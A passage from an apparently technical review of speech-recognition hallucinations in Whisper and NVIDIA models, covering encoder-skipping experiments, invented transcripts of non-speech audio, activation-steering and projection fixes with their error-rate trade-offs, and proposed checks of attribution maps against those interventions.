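A comparable experiment on two other recognisers had a different result. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) skipped single encoder blocks in two NVIDIA models whose output stages are much simpler than Whisper's decoder. Skipping a middle block had little effect. When they skipped the last block, almost no transcript from the first model shared a four-word sequence with the reference, and the second model was also badly affected. The output was garbled in one model and repetitive in the other, and an automatic judge found no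 fluent invention in 354 outputs from this and related interventions. Losing the connection to the sound is therefore not enough to produce a believable false transcript. The contrast with Whisper suggests that a decoder with strong expectations about text is also necessary, although the experiments differ in other ways.

### Transcripts of recordings without speech

When a recording contains no speech, any text must come from the model's expectations about text or from noise it mistook for speech. Whisper has transcribed a jackhammer as "thank you" and a rooster as "i'm the best". A SPES map for "thank you" would still score some part of the jackhammer noise highest.

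Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, reduced such inventions by changing the encoder's activations. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to re-express activations as a long list of features with few active at once, turns the 768 numbers that the small Whisper uses for each moment into 6,144 features. Aparin and colleagues found the 25 features that best separated noises that pass Whisper's own filter from noises that don't. They then shifted those features in the last encoder layer:

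new feature = old feature ± 3 × its average value

The sign is negative for features associated with invented text and positive for the others. On 26,963 recordings without speech, the rate of invented text fell from 72.63% to 14.11%.

This rate is calculated from Whisper's scores, however, not by counting transcripts. A recording counts as an invention if Whisper gives it a no-speech probability below 0.6 or gives its text a high enough confidence score. The steering may therefore have worked mainly by improving Whisper's detection of speech. It also raised the WER on one English test set from 9.60 to 12.38. On the Chinese version, it raised the character error rate from 21.96 to 79.01, perhaps because the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese.

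Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, changed the decoder instead. They found a few directions in which its activations differ between noises that lead to text and noises that don't, and removed that part of the activations. The share of noise recordings that still produced actual text after Whisper's no-speech filter, averaged over three model sizes and three collections, fell from 31.31% to 2.44%. It fell to 3.74% when they intervened only on recordings that Whisper had already flagged as possibly containing no speech. For the largest model, intervening on every recording raised the WER on clear audiobooks from 4.06 to 12.95 and made Whisper reject 10.5% of the real speech. With the selective version, the WER rose only to 6.17 and Whisper rejected 2.9% of the speech. An ordinary speech detector placed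 before Whisper removed almost as many hallucinated transcripts and rejected no speech.

The two definitions give very different rates, so the reductions can't be compared directly. For the small Whisper model on the same 8,732 city noises, before any intervention, Aparin and colleagues report 67.09% and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report 12.33%. Both interventions work, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, so being able to stop an error at some point in a network doesn't mean the error began there.

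### Checking the maps against the interventions

No one seems to have compared SPES or any other map of the recording with these internal interventions on the same transcripts. A comparison could start with the 153 sentences in which Whisper wrote the expected word rather than the spoken one. A contrastive map could show which parts of the recording led the model to write "rice" and not "lice". If context caused the error, hiding "white" or other words of the sentence should make "lice" more likely, and a faithful map should give those words high scores. Hiding the first consonant of "lice" should barely weaken "rice", or even strengthen it. Where noise inside the model restored "lice", the correction shows that the sound was still available, so a map that attributes the error to an unclear recording would be wrong.

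Silencing words, as Sailor and colleagues did, would allow a simpler check on ordinary speech. The audio scores over a word, before any rescaling, should be low if the recogniser still writes the word after it is silenced, and high if it doesn't.
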